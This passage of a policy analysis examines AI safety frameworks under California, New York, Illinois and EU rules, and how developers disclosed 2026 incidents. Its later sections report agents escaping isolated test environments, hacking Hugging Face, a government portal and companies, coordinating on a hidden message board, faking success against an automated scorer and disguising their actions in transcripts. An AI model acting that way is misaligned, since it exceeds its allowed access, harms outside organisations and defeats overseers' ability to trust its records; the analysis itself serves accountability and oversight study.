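OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project had read it to mean that the High rating was enough to require the extra safeguards. OpenAI pointed to the safety report released with the model, which says the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Under OpenAI's reading, the company could release the model without the safeguards if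 it judged that the model lacked this autonomy.

SB 53 makes the framework binding but doesn't settle whose interpretation of it prevails. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they may be reluctant to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI also couldn't rely on good faith alone, because the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework.

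If OpenAI's clarification only explained what the clause had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to publish. If it narrowed the clause, it may have been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI's staff understood the clause to mean before they tested the model, for example from a memo or earlier training material. The law doesn't require OpenAI to publish those documents.

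The clarification still has some value for outsiders, because OpenAI has now told them that a model with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy needs the extra safeguards. If OpenAI releases such a model without those safeguards, it can't easily defend the decision by saying the clause was ambiguous. It could revise the clause, but then it would probably have to publish its reasons.

The case also shows how the law could discourage caution. OpenAI drew the complaint partly because it gave the model a High rating without being sure the model deserved it. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence, the Midas Project would have found it much harder to argue that the safeguards were required. Lawyers might now advise companies to wait for such evidence. The law could reduce this risk by treating a precautionary rating more leniently when the company says clearly which safeguards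 it is applying and which it isn't.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for a breach of SB 53's publication and reporting rules. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties can't sue over noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The Midas Project could therefore publicise its claim and report it to the state, but it couldn't sue.

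By early December 2026, the Attorney General doesn't appear to have brought a public case under the law or announced a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. This is weak evidence that companies complied. The state may be investigating privately, may have decided the complaint was wrong, or may lack the staff to pursue it.

In February, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, so its website gave contact details for companies to use in the meantime. Wiener said that month that it was too soon to judge the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), still described California in November as being at the beginning of implementation. The choices it identifies include how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents.

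The federal government could also weaken SB 53 before California has enforced it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims for a uniform national policy and discourages state regulation of AI. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, which takes effect in stages. The comparison below draws on the statutes and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

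| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
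| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |

New York's law was originally tougher. The earlier text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it would also have let the Attorney General read companies' unredacted safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The two states now require identical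 frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law. This is one advantage over California, where SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power to designate federal incident-reporting rules that companies can follow instead of the state's. If a term such as "material modification" proves unclear, New York may be able to clarify it without waiting for the legislature.

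Unlike California, which dropped its audit requirement, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes.

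The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, and explain any material deviation and the company's reasons for it. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power. The lead auditor must sign the report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

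An audit like this could have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. Since Illinois also requires a company to comply with its own framework, an auditor would have had to decide which reading of the clause to apply, and could have asked to see how OpenAI's staff had understood it. The public might then have learned the answer without a lawsuit. But the audit checks compliance, so a company with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a precise framework.

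The state may see less than the auditor. The company sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the act's provision for giving them access on request also refers to a copy "with redactions". An official who suspects the company has hidden an important finding may therefore need to open an investigation to see it.

Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and independence to limit the number of eligible auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with audits. The independence rule could raise questions about partnerships such as the one between Accenture and Anthropic, since the act doesn't define a financial interest.

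### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. Providers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties, which also apply to companies that don't sign it. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security sends its framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

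The code calls for measurable risk thresholds, so a framework that follows it has to be more precise than the American laws require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based mainly on that chapter might look like, with sample wording and placeholders for a company's own details.

The public, however, may see less, because signatories have to publish only summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. In California, a large developer must publish the framework itself, subject to redactions.

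A company can give the AI Office an exact threshold that would help an attacker or a competitor if published, so it has less reason to be vague. The office can then check whether the company crossed that threshold. Outsiders have to trust the office to check, and without the full text, they can't tell whether it was too lenient. California lets anyone read a company's promise and complain, as the Midas Project did, but it also lets the company write a promise that is hard to break.

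### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to make its commitments vaguer. Suppose its safeguards normally keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1 percent. If it promises to stay below 1 percent and a test finds 1.4 percent, it has violated SB 53. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the same test result doesn't clearly show a violation. Users are equally safe in both cases, but outsiders can check only the numerical promise.

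Companies can also respond by moving ambitious promises into a separate, voluntary document, as Anthropic can with its two frameworks. This may be better than deleting the promises, because outsiders can still read them and criticise the company for ignoring them. But readers may wrongly assume that the promises are legally binding.

There isn't yet much evidence that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework in August 2025, before Newsom signed the bill. Google DeepMind had already chosen vague wording for some of its commitments. The bill had been before the legislature since January 2025, so these companies could have been preparing for it, but they also had older reasons to prefer flexible promises, such as competition and uncertainty about how to test models.

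The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than half an hour. A fine this size seems unlikely by itself to determine how companies write their frameworks, since bad publicity or a long investigation could cost far more. It also gives a company little incentive to keep a promise that would delay an important product, unless the state counts many separate violations. The European Commission can fine providers that violate the AI Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives them a stronger reason to comply and to choose their words carefully.

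The law could instead set minimum contents, so that a company can't lower its legal risk by leaving out details. The usual objection is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point. This is a good argument against writing specific test thresholds into a statute, such as a 60 percent score on a particular biology exam.

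This argument is weaker against requiring each company to choose and publish its own figure. A state could require a framework to name the body that judges each threshold and to explain when the company expects to use a "may" clause. After testing a model, the company would have to publish the test, the score and the cutoff it applied, redacting details that would help an attacker. The company could still change the test as the science improved, as long as it gave a reason.

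Some companies would choose an easy cutoff. The invented company could raise its threshold from 60 to 80 percent, and its model would pass comfortably at 57. But a numerical threshold would let biologists ask why a model that answers 79 percent of questions about laboratory work needs no extra safeguards, which they couldn't do if the threshold were "meaningful help".

More precise promises would also lead to more breaches, many of them minor, as when Anthropic finished tests three days late. A state could reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own breach and corrects it quickly. SB 53 already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, but it doesn't mention self-reporting. Without such a reduction, requiring minimum contents might lead companies to choose cutoffs so lenient that they would never miss them.

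New York is probably the best place to try this, because its new office can write rules. The office could start with the disclosures companies make after testing. But the legislature chose to match California's requirements, and a company could argue that the office has no power to require more than the statute does.

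## Whether conduct matched the commitments

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but only if someone detects the violation. Outsiders can look for evidence that a company acted on each of its promises. After an accident, they can also compare the company's account with what other people found.

### The audit of the White House commitments

The most systematic audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked for evidence that sixteen companies had kept promises older than most safety frameworks. Fifteen of the companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders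 who report flaws.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Three of these concern model weights: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for them, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to "advance privacy".

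OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent overall but only 17 percent for protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. No company satisfied all three indicators on weights, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats.

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept its promise, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments promised publication of anything, and companies have good reason to withhold details of their defences that could help thieves. Some of the eleven companies also develop few models of their own, so they have fewer weights to protect. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so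 the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some promises than on others. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company that offered such rewards would normally advertise them, because outsiders can't respond to a reward they haven't heard of, so silence suggests that the company offered none. Silence is much weaker evidence that a company has no programme to catch disloyal employees, because such a programme can work without being advertised.

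A good score can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation.

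OpenAI's 83 percent therefore means that it had published evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators, not that it had kept 83 percent of its promises. It earned the point for sharing information with governments because it had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. The agreement showed that OpenAI had a way to share information with one government, but not how quickly it would pass on bad news or whether it would also tell other governments.

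The researchers suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, stating what they did about each part and whether they would have done it without the commitment. These reports would clarify many of the zeros, although outsiders would still need a way to verify them.

### Products and models without their own documents

A company can publish a system card for a model and nothing about the products it builds on that model. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, a project led by the University of Cambridge, covers 30 prominent AI agents (systems that can use tools and act on a user's behalf), based on information available up to the end of 2025. Only four had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testing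 for 23, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so their developers can cite that model's card. But Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that behaviour important to safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory, which a test of the model alone may miss. The gaps in safety information were largest for the agents that act most independently. The researchers couldn't find 64 percent of the safety information they looked for on agents that browse the web, compared with 43 percent for chat agents.

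These figures show that the usual documents can leave out the version of a system that people use. They aren't a count of broken promises, because a company that promises a card for each major model hasn't promised one for each product.

Several developers have also released models without a model card or system card at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later.

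Whether OpenAI broke its White House commitments depends on the meaning of "current". The commitments, which OpenAI signed in July 2023, cover models more powerful than the "current" frontier and give GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" refers to the date of signing, GPT-4.1 was probably covered. If it refers to the date of each release, OpenAI had a reasonable case, because stronger models were already available. Google's explanation is weaker, because people outside the company could use its model from the first day, whatever Google called the release.

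xAI never signed the White House commitments. It did sign the Seoul commitments, which call for transparency but don't set a deadline for a model card. Since January 2026, a large developer that left a similar gap would probably be breaking California law, because SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of deployment.

### The dates of four sets of breaches

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside organisations' systems during the developers' tests. These incidents make it possible to check what the companies knew and how soon they disclosed it.

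| Developer and target | Breach | Company found out | Affected organisations heard | Authorities heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | No notice mentioned in OpenAI's July post | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The agency that runs the portal on 10 September, the national signals agency on 15 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
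| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had not yet reached one of them by 30 July | No notice mentioned in Anthropic's post | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Date not given | Date not given | 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal |

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in August, in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, that the public knew about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. The cases in the table partly contradict this. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach before OpenAI said anything, and a newspaper and a government later revealed two of the other cases. Only Anthropic's breaches were first made public by the developer.

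But Freedman and Hadfield are right that the developers have the evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, and neither had the Australian government. Even Hugging Face, which detected the attack on its own, needed OpenAI's records to confirm where it came from. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed outside organisations would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

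### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face, and when

The breach happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted for them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face using login details that people had left exposed online.

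OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to the breach. It called the findings preliminary and said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That was accurate, but the account did not mention that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

Those signs appear in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the shared software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw agents using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

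In early July, the agents' activity knocked the shared software offline, and staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out again through a different flaw. The incident-response leaders had not realised how important the message board was.

After Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, another alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

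According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This part of its account is fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing history. It also means that OpenAI's first account, though quick, left out the facts that mattered most for judging its internal controls.

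OpenAI kept the original July post online and added dated updates above it, so readers can see how the account changed. The post had described one of the two models involved as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI explained that it was a research prototype never meant for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the prototype was comparable in scale to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was the main driver of the breach. A model that stays inside the company normally gets no system card, so the public had no document for judging the prototype's risks.

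In the same update, OpenAI promised to review the incident under the Preparedness Framework with its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee. The outcome of that review would be the most direct evidence of whether OpenAI thinks it followed its framework, since a technical report can explain how the agents escaped without settling whether the company was obliged to have stronger safeguards.

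### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee investigate the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

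The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents gave each other assignments, and some took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the group.

OpenAI and METR reached different conclusions about why the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's July post said they did it to get solutions to the test, and its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal a solution. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for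 ways to fake success convincingly.

This disagreement matters beyond the one incident. If agents were only trying to get the answers, OpenAI could solve much of the problem by blocking access to them. If they were trying to fool the scorer, the problem affects any test that relies on automated scoring, including tests that companies use to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The investigators also found passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated where agents had disguised what they did. The disguises they saw were small, but company staff and outside investigators both depend on such transcripts to find out what happened.

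The investigation couldn't check OpenAI's account of who saw which warning and why nobody stopped the tests, which is the part that reflects worst on its staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the review as covering only that last week. The scope excluded the incidents in May, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so the public has only OpenAI's word for how its staff handled the warnings.

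OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that the report notes any other redaction important to their conclusions. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also improved the investigation by inviting the investigators back and giving them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out that their data was incomplete. An outside team that could not request more data would have had to publish weaker findings or guess what was missing.

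METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models involved and their training data. To find out whether a company kept its commitments, the researchers would also need access to its alerts and the staff who responded to them.

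### The 84 days before OpenAI told Australia

The Medicare breach did less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI took much longer to report it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When an Australian government website for Medicare statistics blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the block and read files that weren't public. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

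The agent gained access on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), and OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the website 84 days later, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia.

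OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some delay was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as it did with Hugging Face, which it contacted on the day it found the connection. Hugging Face had already announced its breach, while nobody in Australia knew about theirs, but two cases are too few to establish that OpenAI moves faster when the victim has already noticed.

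OpenAI caused a further delay by sending the warning to an inbox that the agency keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

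On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a policy for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models and reports on six incidents. It left out the Medicare breach. The policy puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". The six reports came from faster tracks. A slower track can protect a victim that hasn't yet fixed the flaw, but a reader of the new policy would have had no sign that OpenAI knew of a breach at a government website.

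The Australian government shares responsibility for the last two weeks of the delay in disclosing the breach. The agency's security chief told a minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government itself announced the breach two weeks after OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the announcement, in which Albanese added that the investigation would look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

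### One fault in testing, several disclosures

Anthropic's and Google's breaches came from the same fault at a contractor, Irregular, so their disclosures are easier to compare. Irregular ran hacking exercises against fictional targets. The exercises should have had no internet access, but they did, and some models attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search for such cases after OpenAI's disclosure. The company began its review on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

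That account includes details that reflect badly on Anthropic. In four runs, its Opus 4.7 model identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic admits that it could have caught the problem earlier by monitoring the tests as they ran. It describes the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, a more favourable reading that outsiders couldn't check from the post alone. Anthropic said it was talking to METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts. It reported a fourth incident after giving its count in July.

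Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Meta disclosed its incident in August. Google confirmed its three incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Its Gemini model had guessed a password in one case and used login details found in public online records in the other two. Google's security vice president, Heather Adkins, said that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google notified authorities, but gives no date.

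Google said it didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is hard to accept in full, because the model stopped only after it had entered real companies' systems. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Adkins also said that Google had worked with the contractor on changes to its testing, so at least one safeguard had needed fixing. Google did tell the people most directly affected. But without the newspaper's report, someone comparing the developers' public records in September would have found incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI and none at Google, and might have concluded that Google's models were safer.

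### Whether California's deadlines would have run

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Neither of OpenAI's breaches is known to have caused injury or a catastrophe, so they could count as critical safety incidents only under the part of the definition that covers models deceiving their developers.

The Hugging Face breach probably meets this definition. The agents evaded controls meant to isolate them, and some disguised their actions in the transcripts. OpenAI might argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not the company, but the scorer was one of the ways OpenAI checked what its models did. The law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, since this test measured hacking ability. The law also requires that the incident demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is the most debatable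 part. It would be awkward for OpenAI to deny this, though, because it described the abilities the agents showed as "a critical shift in the security landscape" in its own report.

The deadline would depend on what counts as discovering the incident.

| Possible moment of discovery | Date | Deadline 15 days later |
|---|---|---|
| An alert leads staff to the agents' message board | 27 June | 12 July |
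| Staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control | 5 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 4 August |
| Outside investigators begin work and could first find the disguised actions | 29 July | 13 August |

The earliest of these deadlines falls in the middle of the attack. If staff had needed to decide in late June whether to report the message board to the state, someone senior might have asked what the agents were doing with it. But the evidence of deception was weaker then, so OpenAI could reasonably argue for one of the later dates. It told the public on 21 July, but that doesn't count as a report to the state. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

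The reporting deadline probably never started for the Medicare breach, because the agent got past the defences of a government website and nothing published so far shows that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had counted, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, its report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the agency whose website the agent had entered.

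A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't count much of the delay. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for longer than OpenAI took to report it afterward. Anthropic published within a week of finding its three incidents, but at least one had gone unnoticed since April. A rule could require developers to check the records of high-risk tests within, say, two weeks of running them. Anthropic took two days to find its three incidents once it looked, though OpenAI's review of billions of runs was a much bigger job.
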